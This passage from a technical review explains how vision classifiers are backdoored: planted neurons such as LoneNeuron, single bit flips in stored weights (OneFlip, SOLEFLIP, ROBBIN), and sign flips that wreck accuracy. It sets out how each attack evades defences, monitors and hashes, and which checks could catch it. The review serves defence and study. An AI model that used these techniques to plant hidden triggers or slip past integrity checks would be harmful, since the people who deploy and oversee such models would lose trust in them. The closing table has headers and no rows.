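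Testing an edited network on a validation set puts an upper bound on how often the edit affects ordinary pictures. If the network gives the expected outputs on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures, the owner can be 95% confident that the edit affects fewer than about 3 in 10,000 pictures of that kind. But a backdoor doesn't have to affect any ordinary picture, because the attacker supplies the trigger. Testing 100,000 pictures would make the bound ten times lower, but those pictures would still be very unlikely to include anything like the trigger.

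Tyukin and colleagues propose four safeguards:

- **Narrower layers.** An owner can convert wide layers into deeper, narrower ones, which leaves the attacker fewer dimensions.
- **A harder search for triggers.** The owner can add randomness or make the gradients less informative. Tyukin and colleagues concede that attackers can sometimes get around this.
- **Pruning.** The owner can remove neurons that the network doesn't need, so that the attacker has fewer to overwrite.
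- **Hashing.** A hash is a short code computed from all the weights, and it changes if any weight does. The owner can compute it repeatedly while the model is in use.

They did not test these safeguards against an attack. Hashing is the most direct, since it would expose a changed neuron whatever the neuron does. But the owner needs a hash from before the edit. If an employee alters the model before the owner computes the reference hash, the altered model will pass every later check.

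Pruning also has limits. An attacker can still add a neuron to a pruned network, although someone who knows the intended size of each layer could notice the extra one. Each of the 85 neurons in the CIFAR-10 network was dispensable on its own, but removing several together may do more damage, as it did in the ablation experiments on MNIST.

### LoneNeuron

In *LoneNeuron*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) placed a backdoor near the network's input by inserting one unit just after the first convolution. Each activation there depends on only a small area of the picture, so an attacker can control it by changing a few nearby pixels. The same team also ran the study of how well people notice 20 kinds of attack.

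The unit receives 32 activations from fixed places in the first layer's output. It uses only one binary digit of each activation, and changing that digit would barely affect the activation's value. If all 32 digits match the attacker's secret pattern, the unit changes the layer's output so that the rest of the network produces the attacker's label. If even one digit differs, the unit outputs zero and the network behaves as before.

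A picture has a 1 in 2³² chance, or about 1 in 4.3 billion, of matching a 32-digit binary pattern by accident. Liu and colleagues checked this calculation with more than 400 million tests on ordinary pictures, using patterns of several lengths. Pictures matched an eight-digit pattern between 0.37% and 0.40% of the time, close to the expected 0.39% (1 in 256), and never matched a 32-digit pattern. An owner with 10,000 validation pictures would have roughly a 1 in 430,000 chance of setting off the unit.

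To turn a picture into a trigger, a program tries small random changes to the pixels behind the 32 activations until all the digits match. On CIFAR-10 it changes at most 36 of the 1,024 pixels, and their values by no more than 3 levels. Liu and colleagues call the result a watermark. Many different watermarks produce the same 32 digits, and a desktop computer found 1,000 of them for one picture in about two seconds or less. The attacker can therefore use a new one each time, leaving no fixed mark for a detector to learn.

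The experiments used eight networks and five datasets: handwritten digits, traffic signs, faces, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Each network was tested 100 million times, once for every combination of 1,000 pictures, 1,000 secret patterns and 100 watermarks. The attack succeeded 100% of the time on all eight networks, and their accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed the same to two decimal places.

The attack also reached 100% on a vision transformer. The transformer's first step works like a convolution, so the extra unit can use that step's output in the same way.

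The perfect success rate is not very surprising, because the program keeps changing a picture until it matches the pattern, so every trigger is certain to set off the unit. The tests mainly confirm that the unit's output is strong enough to override the original label in any picture.

In AlexNet, the extra unit brought 5,267 new weights, about 0.009% of the network's 61 million.

The watermark depends on exact pixel values, so JPEG compression destroyed about nine out of ten watermarks. To address this, Liu and colleagues added a watermark, compressed the picture and repeated the process until a watermark survived. At a quality setting of 80%, more than 90% of pictures had a surviving watermark after 30 rounds. However, the attacker has to know the quality setting, and the method doesn't work for pictures that the system takes with its own camera.

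### Nine detectors

Liu and colleagues tested LoneNeuron against nine existing defences. Some look for triggers in the pictures, while others examine the network or its responses.

| Defence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blends the picture with others and checks how much the label varies | No better than chance |
| Februus | Removes the most influential area and fills it in | Cut the attack's success to 88.84% on traffic signs and 77.68% on CIFAR-10; above 95% after the attacker adapted |
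| Neural Cleanse | Searches for an unusually small change that leads to one label | Score of 1.585, below the alarm threshold of 2 |
| ABS | Stimulates suspicious neurons and tries to reconstruct their trigger | The unit's output stayed at zero, even when Liu and colleagues pointed ABS to it |
| ANP | Prunes neurons that respond to fragile features | Removed the backdoor from a CIFAR-10 network at a cost of 3.3 points of accuracy; failed after the attacker adapted |
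| NeuronInspect | Maps which areas of clean pictures matter for each label | Same maps as for a clean network |
| ULP and MNTD | Run special test inputs and classify the network by its outputs | Labelled the network as clean |
| SCAn | Looks for attacked pictures that form a separate group within a class | Worked on the simpler datasets; failed after the attacker adapted |

Liu and colleagues describe LoneNeuron as evading all nine defences, but Februus, ANP and SCAn each had some effect until the attack was changed to counter them individually. An attacker who plants the neuron before knowing which defence the owner will use may do less well.

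Most of the other failures occur because the methods study how the network behaves on clean or artificial pictures, and the added unit outputs zero on all of them. None of the nine methods compares the network's structure with a trusted design, which would reveal an extra unit directly. Liu and colleagues note that research on such defences generally assumes that nobody has tampered with the model's code.

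They also trained four networks to tell watermarked pictures from clean ones, using 10,000 examples of each. All four stayed at 50% accuracy. Networks of the same types had detected simpler triggers at least 98.6% of the time.

Retraining the whole network disables LoneNeuron because it changes the first layer's weights, so the old watermarks no longer produce the right digits. The unit stays in the network but can't be used. But retraining ImageNet classifiers on a subset of 35,000 pictures reduced their accuracy by 3% to 15%. Many users retrain only the last layers of a downloaded model, and the attack still works every time when they do.

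People could not see the watermarks either. Liu and colleagues sent a questionnaire to more than 300 undergraduates and received 213 responses. Each student saw 20 pairs of pictures and marked whether the two looked identical.

| Second picture in the pair | Marked as different |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the original | 4.3% |
| LoneNeuron watermark | 4.5% |
| Faint change to every pixel (FGSM) | 40.7% |
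| JPEG compression at 60% quality | 52.7% |
| Small black-and-white trigger patch (TrojanNet) | 67.3% |

The rate for exact copies is the false alarm rate, and the rate for LoneNeuron is practically the same, so students effectively couldn't see the watermark even with the original alongside. They noticed ordinary JPEG compression far more often, so even a careful viewer would have more reason to suspect a harmless JPEG file than an image with a LoneNeuron trigger.

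### Who inspects a model's code

An extra unit should be easy to find in the code that defines the network, if someone reads it. Liu and colleagues surveyed 400 people, including research-paper authors, contributors to open-source projects and students. About 94% had used models from the internet or other third parties. The table shows how those users said they usually check such models, and they could choose more than one answer.

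| | Machine-learning researchers | Practitioners | Students | Security researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number who had used such models | 186 | 87 | 72 | 31 |
| Measure accuracy on a dataset | 73.7% | 62.1% | 51.4% | 67.7% |
| Read the code | 44.6% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 54.8% |
| Use a scanning tool | 9.1% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 9.7% |
| Use the model without checking it | 22.0% | 27.6% | 45.8% | 35.5% |

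The most common check in every group is measuring accuracy, which neither LoneNeuron nor a successful stealth attack affects. The survey probably overstates how many people read the code, because users reported their own behavior and those who care about security may have been more likely to respond. The figure for security researchers comes from only 31 people.

Reading the code may not reveal the attack either. Liu and colleagues showed the code for LoneNeuron to seven industry practitioners, who all considered it normal. LoneNeuron resembles the side branches that large networks often contain, which split off and rejoin the main path. However, an anonymous reviewer of the paper noticed unexplained fixed numbers that determine which activations the unit uses. Liu and colleagues describe ways to avoid such numbers, one of which makes the model up to 1.2% larger.

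Seven readers are too few to show reliably how often a careful inspection would succeed. Liu and colleagues accept that suspicion is subjective and don't claim that the code is undetectable. They also report that GitHub's security scanner passed every backdoored model they uploaded, and that none of the popular model-sharing platforms checked for backdoors at the time. Comparing the code line by line with the original developer's version would be more reliable, because it doesn't depend on whether the extra lines look suspicious.

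### Inspecting the weights

A stealth attack that overwrites an existing neuron changes only the stored weights. The network keeps the same layers and number of units, so comparing code would not expose the attack. Without a trusted copy of the weights, a defender has to look for neurons that seem unusual.

One sign of tampering is that the attacker's neuron does not activate on any ordinary picture. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025) showed in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* that owners can use the same kind of neuron to protect their models. In one version, the neuron responds only to a secret picture, which lets an owner prove that a stolen model is theirs. In another, the model works properly only if the user adds a small secret patch to each picture.

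Sutton and colleagues point out that a silent neuron is easier to find for someone who wants to remove such a watermark, so they also describe a version that adds the secret weights to those of a working neuron. That neuron still responds to ordinary pictures, so a search for silent neurons would miss it. An attacker could presumably hide a backdoor in the same way, though this might slightly change the outputs that the owner checks.

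AI agents can now both plant and find such edits. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues, 2026), agents backdoored models that process images and text by changing as little as 0.0003% of the weights. An agent that inspected only the weights then flagged every backdoored model, with no false alarms.

In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues report less favourable figures for language models with fewer than ten edited neurons. Without a clean copy for comparison, their detectors flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the clean ones. If one in 100 downloaded models had a backdoor, more than nine in ten of their warnings would be false.

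## Flipping one bit of a stored weight

Editing or adding a neuron requires write access to the model, but Rowhammer lets an attacker flip a stored bit without that access. Unlike a disturbed activation, the changed weight remains until someone reloads the model. Depending on the bit, the flip can plant a backdoor or make the classifier misclassify nearly every image.

### What each bit does to a weight

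A network that runs at full precision stores each weight in the 32-bit format described earlier. The value of the weight is

v = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f),

where s is the sign bit, e is the exponent read as a whole number, and f is the fraction that the digit bits encode. For a weight of 0.75, s is 0, the exponent bits are 01111110 (126), and f is 0.5, so the value is 2⁻¹ × 1.5. The table shows what four different flips do to this weight, using examples from Li, Meng and colleagues, in *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, a 2025 paper from George Mason University.

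| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign bit | −0.75 |
| First exponent bit | 2.55 × 10³⁸ |
| Last exponent bit | 1.5 |
| Second digit bit | 0.875 |

Flipping an exponent bit has the largest effect. From right to left, the exponent bits stand for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, and turning one from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2 to that power. The rightmost bit doubles the weight, the next one quadruples it, and the leftmost one multiplies it by 3.4 × 10³⁸. Flipping a digit bit changes the weight by at most half its value.

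Trained weights mostly lie between −1 and 1, so their first exponent bit is 0. Flipping it makes the weight so large that the network stops working properly, which an owner would notice. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor needs a smaller increase.

OneFlip, the attack by Li and colleagues, therefore selects positive weights whose exponent has exactly one 0 apart from the first bit. Turning that 0 into a 1 gives 01111111, or 127, so the new weight is 1 + f, which lies between 1 and 2. The bit to flip is the last exponent bit in 0.75, the second from last in 0.375 (01111101), and the third from last in 0.09375 (01111011). All three weights become 1.5.

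### How one larger weight becomes a backdoor

OneFlip changes a last-layer weight, which sets how much one unit's output adds to the score of one class. In the example by Li and colleagues, the unit normally outputs 0.1, and a trigger in the picture raises its output to 10.

| | Contribution with weight 0.75 | Contribution with weight 1.5 | Added by the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture (output 0.1) | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
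| Picture with the trigger (output 10) | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

The flip hardly matters for ordinary pictures, but with the trigger it adds 7.5 to the score of the attacker's class. With a weight of 10, an output of only 1.5 would also contribute 15, so the trigger could be weaker, but a single flip can't normally turn a weight between −1 and 1 into 10. Flipping the first exponent bit makes the weight far too large, and flipping any other bit leaves it below 2.

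Earlier attacks often started with a fixed trigger and searched for bits that would make it work. OneFlip reverses the order:

1. On a copy of the model, it lists the suitable last-layer weights. It discards those whose flip lowers accuracy on a set of sample pictures by more than 0.1%.
2. For each remaining unit, it designs a trigger that makes the unit respond strongly.
3. It keeps only combinations of weight and trigger that give all the sample pictures the attacker's label.
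4. The attacker flips the chosen bit in the running system and then submits pictures with the trigger.

The trigger is a pattern Δ that the attacker blends into a picture x with a mask m:

x′ = (1 − m)x + mΔ.

The pattern replaces a pixel where the mask m is 1 and leaves it unchanged where m is 0. The program adjusts the pattern and mask by gradient descent to make the chosen unit's output dominate its layer, with a penalty on the mask's total size. A larger penalty gives a fainter trigger but a weaker response. Li and colleagues chose a compromise by looking at example pictures, and did not test whether other people notice the trigger. The same trigger works on any picture.

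The attack works only with both the trigger and the bit flip. On CIFAR-10, the classifier gave the attacker's label to 14.26% of pictures with the trigger alone, 10.24% with the flip alone, and 99.96% with both. About 10% would get that label without an attack, because each class contains a tenth of the test pictures.

### OneFlip's results and requirements

Li and colleagues tested OneFlip on three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. The table gives averages over all target classes and five runs.

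| Dataset | Network | Accuracy before the flip | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

On CIFAR-10, the drop in accuracy is equivalent to misclassifying one more of the 10,000 test pictures. The figures are for selected flips, since the program had already discarded weights and triggers that did poorly on the samples. This is a fair way to measure the attack, because a real attacker can make the same selection.

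The attack works much better with the flip than with a change to the picture alone. Li and colleagues also tried to fool the unaltered networks with a single pattern meant to push any picture towards a chosen class, but it succeeded on only 29% to 56% of pictures, depending on the dataset.

Suitable weights are common. In the last layer of the CIFAR-10 network, 789 of the 5,120 weights fit the exponent pattern, with at least 69 for every class. In the ImageNet transformer, 57,574 of 768,000 do, with at least 30 per class. Preparing the attack took about 24 minutes for CIFAR-10 and three days for ImageNet.

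The attacker needs white-box knowledge of the model and some clean sample pictures (1,024 in these tests), but no training data. They must also run a program on the same physical machine as the classifier, and its memory must have a cell that can flip in the right direction. Li and colleagues used two machines with Intel desktop processors, one with DDR3 memory and one with the newer DDR4. They found 22,918 cells that could flip, about half of them from 0 to 1.

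Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low because many companies keep their models secret and an attacker may struggle to get a program onto the right machine. However, many classifiers use publicly available weights, which aren't secret.

### One flip in a quantized network

To save memory, many devices run quantized networks, which often store each weight as an 8-bit whole number and multiply it by a shared scale factor. The weight is

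w = scale × (−128b₇ + 64b₆ + 32b₅ + … + b₀),

where each b is one bit and b₇ determines the sign. With a scale of 0.004, the bits 00000101 stand for 5, or a weight of 0.02. Flipping b₆ gives 69, or 0.276. Flipping b₇ gives −123, or −0.492. As *SANAI* (2026), a method for protecting stored weights, points out, even a flip of the sign bit moves the weight by only half its range. An attacker therefore can't create the enormous values possible in the 32-bit format.

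This limit may help explain why earlier backdoors in quantized networks needed more flips. Wang (2025), in *Your Scale Factors are My Weapon*, flipped bits in the scale factors, each of which affects many weights. With 50 flips, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on five vision transformers. Dong (2023), in *One-bit Flip is All You Need*, needed only one flip on average, but the attacker had to help train the model to be vulnerable.

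*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (Li, Luo and Zeng, 2025) removed that requirement. Its attack, SOLEFLIP, also picks a weight, designs a trigger for it and flips one bit. The paper tested it on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, with several network designs including a vision transformer. The attack succeeded on 98.9% of pictures on average and 99.9% at best, while accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 0.0% on average. Storing weights in fewer bits therefore does not by itself protect a network against a single flip.

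### Sign flips that ruin accuracy

An attacker can also make a classifier useless by flipping bits, without using a trigger. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026) did this in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* by reversing the signs of a few weights. Their basic method needs no images and never runs the network. It flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers, with at most one flip per kernel in convolutional networks.

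They measure the damage relative to the original accuracy:

accuracy reduction = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

| Network | Flips | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 2 chosen sign bits | 99.8% reduction |
| 48 ImageNet networks | 10 chosen sign bits each | more than 60% reduction in 43 of them |
| The same 48 networks | up to 100,000 random sign bits | no consistent reduction |

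A 99.8% reduction would take a network from 80% accuracy to 0.16%, close to the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. Earlier attacks did similar damage but needed more flips and a longer search. *BARE-AI* cites one that cut a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1% by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits.

Galil and colleagues explain the choice of large weights with an approximation from research on which weights a network can do without. Flipping the sign of a weight θ changes it by −2θ. Training has brought the network close to a minimum of its loss, so the gradient there is near zero and the increase in loss depends mainly on the curvature H:

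increase in loss ≈ ½ × (−2θ)² × H = 2θ²H.

Under this approximation, if two weights have the same curvature and one is twice as large, flipping the sign of the larger one does four times as much damage. The approximation is meant for small changes, and flipping the sign of a large weight is a large change, so the approximation is better suited to ranking the weights than to predicting the damage.

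The damage from a flip often depends more on the weight's layer than on its size. In ShuffleNetV2, a small convolutional network, one flip in the first ten layers reduced accuracy by 93.9%, while one flip in the last ten reduced it by 0.01%. Early kernels detect simple features such as edges, and every later layer relies on them.

Two flips in the same kernel can cancel out. An edge detector typically has positive weights on one side and negative weights on the other. Suppose two of its weights are 2 and −2, and both multiply pixels with a value of 100. Flipping the sign bit of the first weight changes the kernel's output by −400, and flipping the sign bit of the second changes it by +400, so flipping both leaves the output unchanged.

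### What an accuracy test notices

An owner who regularly runs labelled test pictures through the network would notice these sign flips at once. Ten pictures would be enough to tell a classifier that is usually right from one that almost never is. The same test would miss OneFlip's backdoor, because on CIFAR-10 pictures without the trigger, the flip reduces the number of correct labels by only about one in 10,000.

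Comparing exact scores would detect the flip better than comparing accuracy. In the OneFlip example, the flip adds 0.075 to one class score on an ordinary picture, which rarely changes the label but is much larger than normal rounding errors. An owner who had saved the original scores for a few test pictures could detect the change. The planted neuron that passed a secret validation set avoids this check because it outputs exactly zero on those pictures. Li and colleagues did not test whether comparing scores works.

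### When other bits flip too

OneFlip's tiny loss of accuracy depends on flipping one bit and no others. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether real memory allows this by running OneFlip against two 32-bit CIFAR-10 networks on three DDR4 memory modules from different manufacturers. Rowhammer also flipped bits that the attacker hadn't chosen, and one stray flip in an exponent can do serious damage.

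| Memory module | Share of memory pages with bits that can flip | ResNet-20 accuracy | ResNet-20 attack success | VGG-16 accuracy | VGG-16 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 90.21% | – | 93.34% | – |
| A (SK Hynix) | 7.1% | little affected | high | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| B (Micron) | 36.7% | 77.7% | 83.2% | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| C (Samsung) | 60.9% | 64.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 70.1% |

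In five of the six cases, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 12 to 41 points, so a routine accuracy test would have exposed the attack. The success rates may be lower partly because Roy and colleagues gave every attack the same trigger, a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, whereas OneFlip normally spreads its trigger wherever it works best. The trigger can't explain the loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, though, because they don't contain it.

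Roy and colleagues then built an attack, also called ROBBIN, that takes the unintended flips into account. It records which bits flip on a particular memory module, then chooses where to place the weights so that all the flips together produce the backdoor. It succeeded at least about 90% of the time on all three modules, and ResNet-20 was still about 85% accurate. For the 8-bit versions, it used 70 to 86 flips on ResNet-20 and 201 to 434 on VGG-16. The attack is more reliable than OneFlip on real hardware, but it lowers ResNet-20's accuracy by about five points, so an owner who tests 1,000 pictures would see roughly 50 more errors.

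As a defence, Roy and colleagues propose keeping the weights out of memory pages known to contain bits that can flip. On module B, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and cut ROBBIN's success rate from 95% to 62% for the 8-bit version and from 90% to 49% for the 32-bit one. The remaining successes don't depend on the flips, because the trigger is a large patch that fools even an undamaged network about half the time.

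The defence would make 7.1% of the pages on module A unavailable for storing weights, and 60.9% of those on module C. Roy and colleagues suggest excluding only the pages where the most bits flip, but they have not tested whether an attacker could adapt to this.

### Checking the file and checking the memory

Hashing the model file detects changes to the file but not a bit flipped in memory, because that flip leaves the file unchanged. Reloading the model from disk restores a clean copy, which removes both the backdoor and the evidence of it. But Li and colleagues note that a flip during the last stage of training would end up in the saved file.

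To catch a flip in a running model, a program has to check the weights in memory. Li and colleagues object that frequent checks use processor time and memory bandwidth, and that checks usually run only at intervals, so an attacker can flip a bit between two of them. But the flip normally stays in place, so the next check should find it. With a check every ten minutes, the attacker has at most ten minutes to use the backdoor, though the classifier's wrong labels in that time may still do harm.

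The time needed to check the weights depends on the size of the model and the type of check. The quantized ResNet-18 with 93 million bits takes up less than 12 megabytes, which a modern computer can read in a few thousandths of a second. *RADAR* (2021) describes a check that runs while the network is classifying, computing a two-bit signature for each group of weights and comparing it with a securely stored original. In a simulation with ResNet-18 on ImageNet, this added less than 1% to the running time. RADAR relies on typical features of one attack that ruins accuracy, so its detection results may not apply to the bits that OneFlip chooses.

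*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes computing a hash of each block of data when a program stores it and again at each use. If the two hashes differ, the program discards the block and recomputes it. The method protects temporary data in language models, but the same principle applies to stored weights. A fast, simple hash is enough because it only has to catch a few flipped bits, not an attacker who can rewrite whole blocks to match the hash.

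A parity bit is an even simpler check. It records whether a group of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. This catches any single flip in the group, the smallest possible attack on the weights, but misses two flips because they cancel out. *SANAI* hides parity bits in the weights themselves, and these bits depend on a secret key. Its tests assume that errors hit only the protected layers and leave the parts of the model that carry the parity bits intact, but an attacker doesn't have to follow these limits.

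According to Li and colleagues, error-correcting memory also makes Rowhammer attacks harder, but most consumer computers don't have it.

### Finding the flip without a trusted copy

Many backdoor detectors need neither a hash nor the original weights. In the supplement to *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* (2025), Neural Cleanse's attempts to reconstruct SOLEFLIP's triggers looked no different for the attacker's class than for five clean classes on each dataset. Li and colleagues argue that such detectors usually run before a model goes into use, and therefore before OneFlip flips the bit.

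Li and colleagues tested retraining, which changes the weights and can make the attacker's copy outdated. They retrained each network for five epochs, or passes through the training data, and let the attacker also try the other lower exponent bits of the chosen weight. The average success rate across all combinations of weight and trigger fell to 13.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.2% on ImageNet, but the best combination on each dataset still reached about 99% or more. An attacker who can't see the retrained weights would have to find that combination by trial and error, so retraining is probably more effective than the best case suggests.

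A defender can also look for unusual weights. DFBScanner, from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), compares the last-layer weights of the different classes, using measures such as their average and their norm (the square root of the sum of their squares). It detected all 40 bit-flip backdoors in two quantized CIFAR-10 networks and raised no false alarms on 20 clean models, taking 0.22 milliseconds per model. In a larger test, it wrongly flagged 4.19% of 382 clean models.

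Those backdoors came from two earlier attacks that flip several bits, not from OneFlip or SOLEFLIP. Whether DFBScanner would detect a single flip depends on the other weights. If a class has 512 weights of about 0.05 each, its weight vector has a length of 1.13, and changing one weight to 1.5 raises that to 1.88. If the weights are about 0.3 each, the same change raises the length only from 6.8 to 6.9.

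Checking each weight separately may be enough to detect OneFlip, which always creates a weight of at least 1 in a layer where weights rarely get that large. An attacker could try to avoid this check with a smaller increase, such as from 0.1875 to 0.75. The trigger would then have to raise the unit's output to about 13 instead of 10 to gain the same 7.5 points, which might make the trigger easier to see. Neither check would catch a sign flip, which leaves the weight's size and the combined length unchanged.

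DFBScanner also often misses backdoors outside the last layer. When Yu and colleagues trained backdoored models with the last layer frozen, the detection rate dropped to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on traffic signs. The attackers in that test controlled the training, but a bit-flip attacker might also avoid detection by choosing a weight in an earlier layer.

*BARE-AI* monitors activations instead of weights. Counters built into the chip record statistics for each layer, such as the share of zeros, and a small detector flags departures from the normal pattern. It detected up to 98% of attacks on vision models, while adding about 10% to the processing time per picture and less than 3% to energy use. This overhead stays the same however many bits an attacker flips. OneFlip would be hard for it to detect, because on ordinary pictures the flip leaves every activation before the class scores unchanged.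 Detection would be most likely when a picture contains the trigger and one unit's output jumps from 0.1 to 10.

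## How detectability compares between pixel changes and internal changes

A one-pixel attack changes the picture, while flipping a sign bit changes the network. Few researchers have measured how well a defender can detect both kinds of change on the same classifier. The closest experiments use faint changes to the whole picture, or visible trigger patches, instead of a single altered pixel. They show what makes each kind of attack detectable, but not which is harder to detect.

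### One monitor for altered pictures and flipped bits

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) tests a small hardware monitor on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 84.0% accuracy. The monitor computes eight numbers for each picture. Two are the mean and spread of the pixel values, three describe activations inside the network, and three measure how confident the output is. The monitor flags the picture if any of the eight falls outside the range seen on clean pictures with the same predicted label.

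The researchers set the ranges to allow about 1% false alarms. They then flipped up to 500 random bits in the 32-bit weights and, separately, changed every colour value in the pictures by up to 8/255.

| What the monitor checked | Share of pictures flagged |
|---|---|
| Clean pictures, intact network | 1.03% |
| Networks whose accuracy the bit flips left unchanged | 1.0% to 1.1% |
| Networks that lost 50 to 74 points of accuracy | 66.5% to 100% (average 88.1%) |
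| Pictures that fooled the network after one gradient step (FGSM) | 1.3% |
| Pictures that fooled the network after ten smaller steps (PGD) | 16.1% |

In this test, harmful bit flips were much easier to detect than altered pictures because they tend to produce unusually large activations, which a range check catches. The altered pictures mostly kept all eight numbers in their normal ranges. The monitor flagged PGD pictures more often than FGSM pictures, partly because it uses separate ranges for each label. A picture of a cat that the network labels a truck may have normal values for a cat but not for a truck. With one set of ranges for all labels, the monitor flagged only 4.1% of PGD pictures.

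The result doesn't apply to every internal attack. The ten harmful networks came from only three series of random flips, and each network had lost more than half of its accuracy. A backdoor such as OneFlip leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so on ordinary pictures the monitor's output would probably be similar to its output for a harmless flip.

Sateesan and Dushku didn't test one-pixel attacks, but the monitor would probably do badly against them too. Turning one mid-grey pixel white raises the mean pixel value of a CIFAR-10 picture by only about 0.0005 on a scale from 0 to 1, so detection would depend on the activations and the output.

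Bit flips also give the monitor more chances, because they affect every picture until someone restores the weights. Sateesan and Dushku raise an alarm when the monitor flags at least two of the last three pictures. If it flags each picture independently with probability p, the chance of an alarm in any three pictures is

3p²(1 − p) + p³.

For the harmful network with the lowest detection rate (p = 0.665), this is 74%, and it exceeds 99% within twelve pictures. For an intact network, it is about 0.03%. An attacker who submits a single altered picture gives the monitor only one chance to detect the change.

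Geissler and colleagues had noticed a related difference when they built their quantile monitor. Harmful memory faults usually raised a few activations by a large amount, while noise, blur or poor contrast in the picture shifted many activations slightly. However, those pictures were not adversarial. A one-pixel attack may fit neither pattern, because it starts as a large change in one place and then spreads.

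### The same detectors on adversarial and trigger pictures

Another way to compare the attacks is to inspect only the pictures that cause errors, not the weights. In *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Detecting Malicious Examples of DNN Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) ran four detectors on adversarial pictures made with a method by Carlini and Wagner, and on pictures with backdoor triggers. They planted the backdoors by training the networks on pictures with the trigger.

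The model mutation detector adds noise to the weights and counts how often the label changes. The layer-label detector predicts a label from each layer's activations and checks whether the label changes suddenly between layers. The other two measure where a picture's features lie relative to those of clean pictures with the same label.

The table gives each detector's AUC, the probability that it rates a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The first number in each cell is for adversarial pictures and the second is for trigger pictures.

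| Dataset and trigger | Model mutation | Layer labels | Feature density | Local dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 4 by 4 square | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.855 / 1.000 | 0.925 / 0.967 |
| Traffic signs, 5 by 5 square | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.907 / 0.993 |
| Faces, square | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.829 / 0.877 |
| Faces, watermark over the whole picture | 0.849 / 0.808 | 0.945 / 0.957 | 0.780 / 0.709 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

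The trigger pictures were easier to detect than the adversarial pictures in ten of the 16 comparisons, harder in five and equal in one. Three of the five harder cases involve the watermark, so the shape of the trigger matters as well as the type of attack. Jin and colleagues explain the general pattern by how far each attack moves a picture. An adversarial change moves it only just across the boundary between two classes, while a trigger has to work on every picture and usually moves them much further.

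For the same reason, a check that works on one kind of picture can fail on the other. Jin and colleagues found that smoothing the picture and classifying it again doesn't expose these triggers. A 3 by 3 median filter would remove an isolated white pixel on a dark background, but it would keep 21 of the 25 pixels in a 5 by 5 white square. Adding a little noise to the weights changes the labels of many adversarial pictures, but trigger pictures keep theirs even when the noise is strong enough to change the labels of most clean pictures. Jin and colleagues therefore had to use a different noise level for each attack.

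*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a newer detector that also responds to both adversarial and trigger pictures. It makes many small changes to a network's weights and records how the loss on each picture changes. If a picture relies on the same features as a set of trusted pictures, its loss tends to rise and fall with theirs. The loss on a trigger picture moves more independently, because the picture relies on a part of the network that ordinary pictures hardly use. On one backdoored CIFAR-10 network, clean, adversarial and trigger pictures formed separate groups. Keenan and colleagues describe their evidence beyond backdoors as preliminary.

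### Why rates from separate papers cannot be ranked

Few direct comparisons exist, and comparing a detection rate for pixel changes from one paper with a rate for bit flips from another can be misleading. Even two monitors that both dealt with noisy pictures had very different results. On ResNet-50, Geissler and colleagues identified the right type of fault in 98.1% of harmful cases, averaged over the types. The monitor by Sateesan and Dushku flagged at most 5.1% of noisy pictures, even at the strongest noise level.

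Much of the difference comes from how the experiments were set up. Geissler and colleagues trained their detector on examples of the same faults and counted only faults that changed the network's answer. Sateesan and Dushku set their ranges using only clean pictures, held false alarms to about 1%, and counted every noisy picture, including those the network still labelled correctly. The networks and noise levels also differed.

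Papers also use scores that sound alike but measure different things. Keenan and colleagues report an average of 0.93 against backdoors, using the defense effectiveness rating:

DER = (drop in attack success − drop in clean accuracy + 1) / 2.

A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that reduces attack success by 90 percentage points and clean accuracy by 4 scores (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93, so a score of 0.93 doesn't mean that 93% of attacks are detected. Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the best score for each test. A defender who doesn't know the attack can't do this.

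A detector can also have a good AUC but a poor detection rate when false alarms are kept rare. The AUC averages over all possible thresholds, including ones that would cause far too many false alarms in practice. Sateesan and Dushku found that the uncertainty of the network's output separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of house numbers with an AUC of 0.836, but detected only 2.8% of the house numbers at a 1% false alarm rate.

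### Where each attack leaves a trace

The table compares the main cases.

| What changes | How long it lasts | Access needed | Trace in the picture? | Trace in the weights? | Does an accuracy test reveal it? | A check that could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
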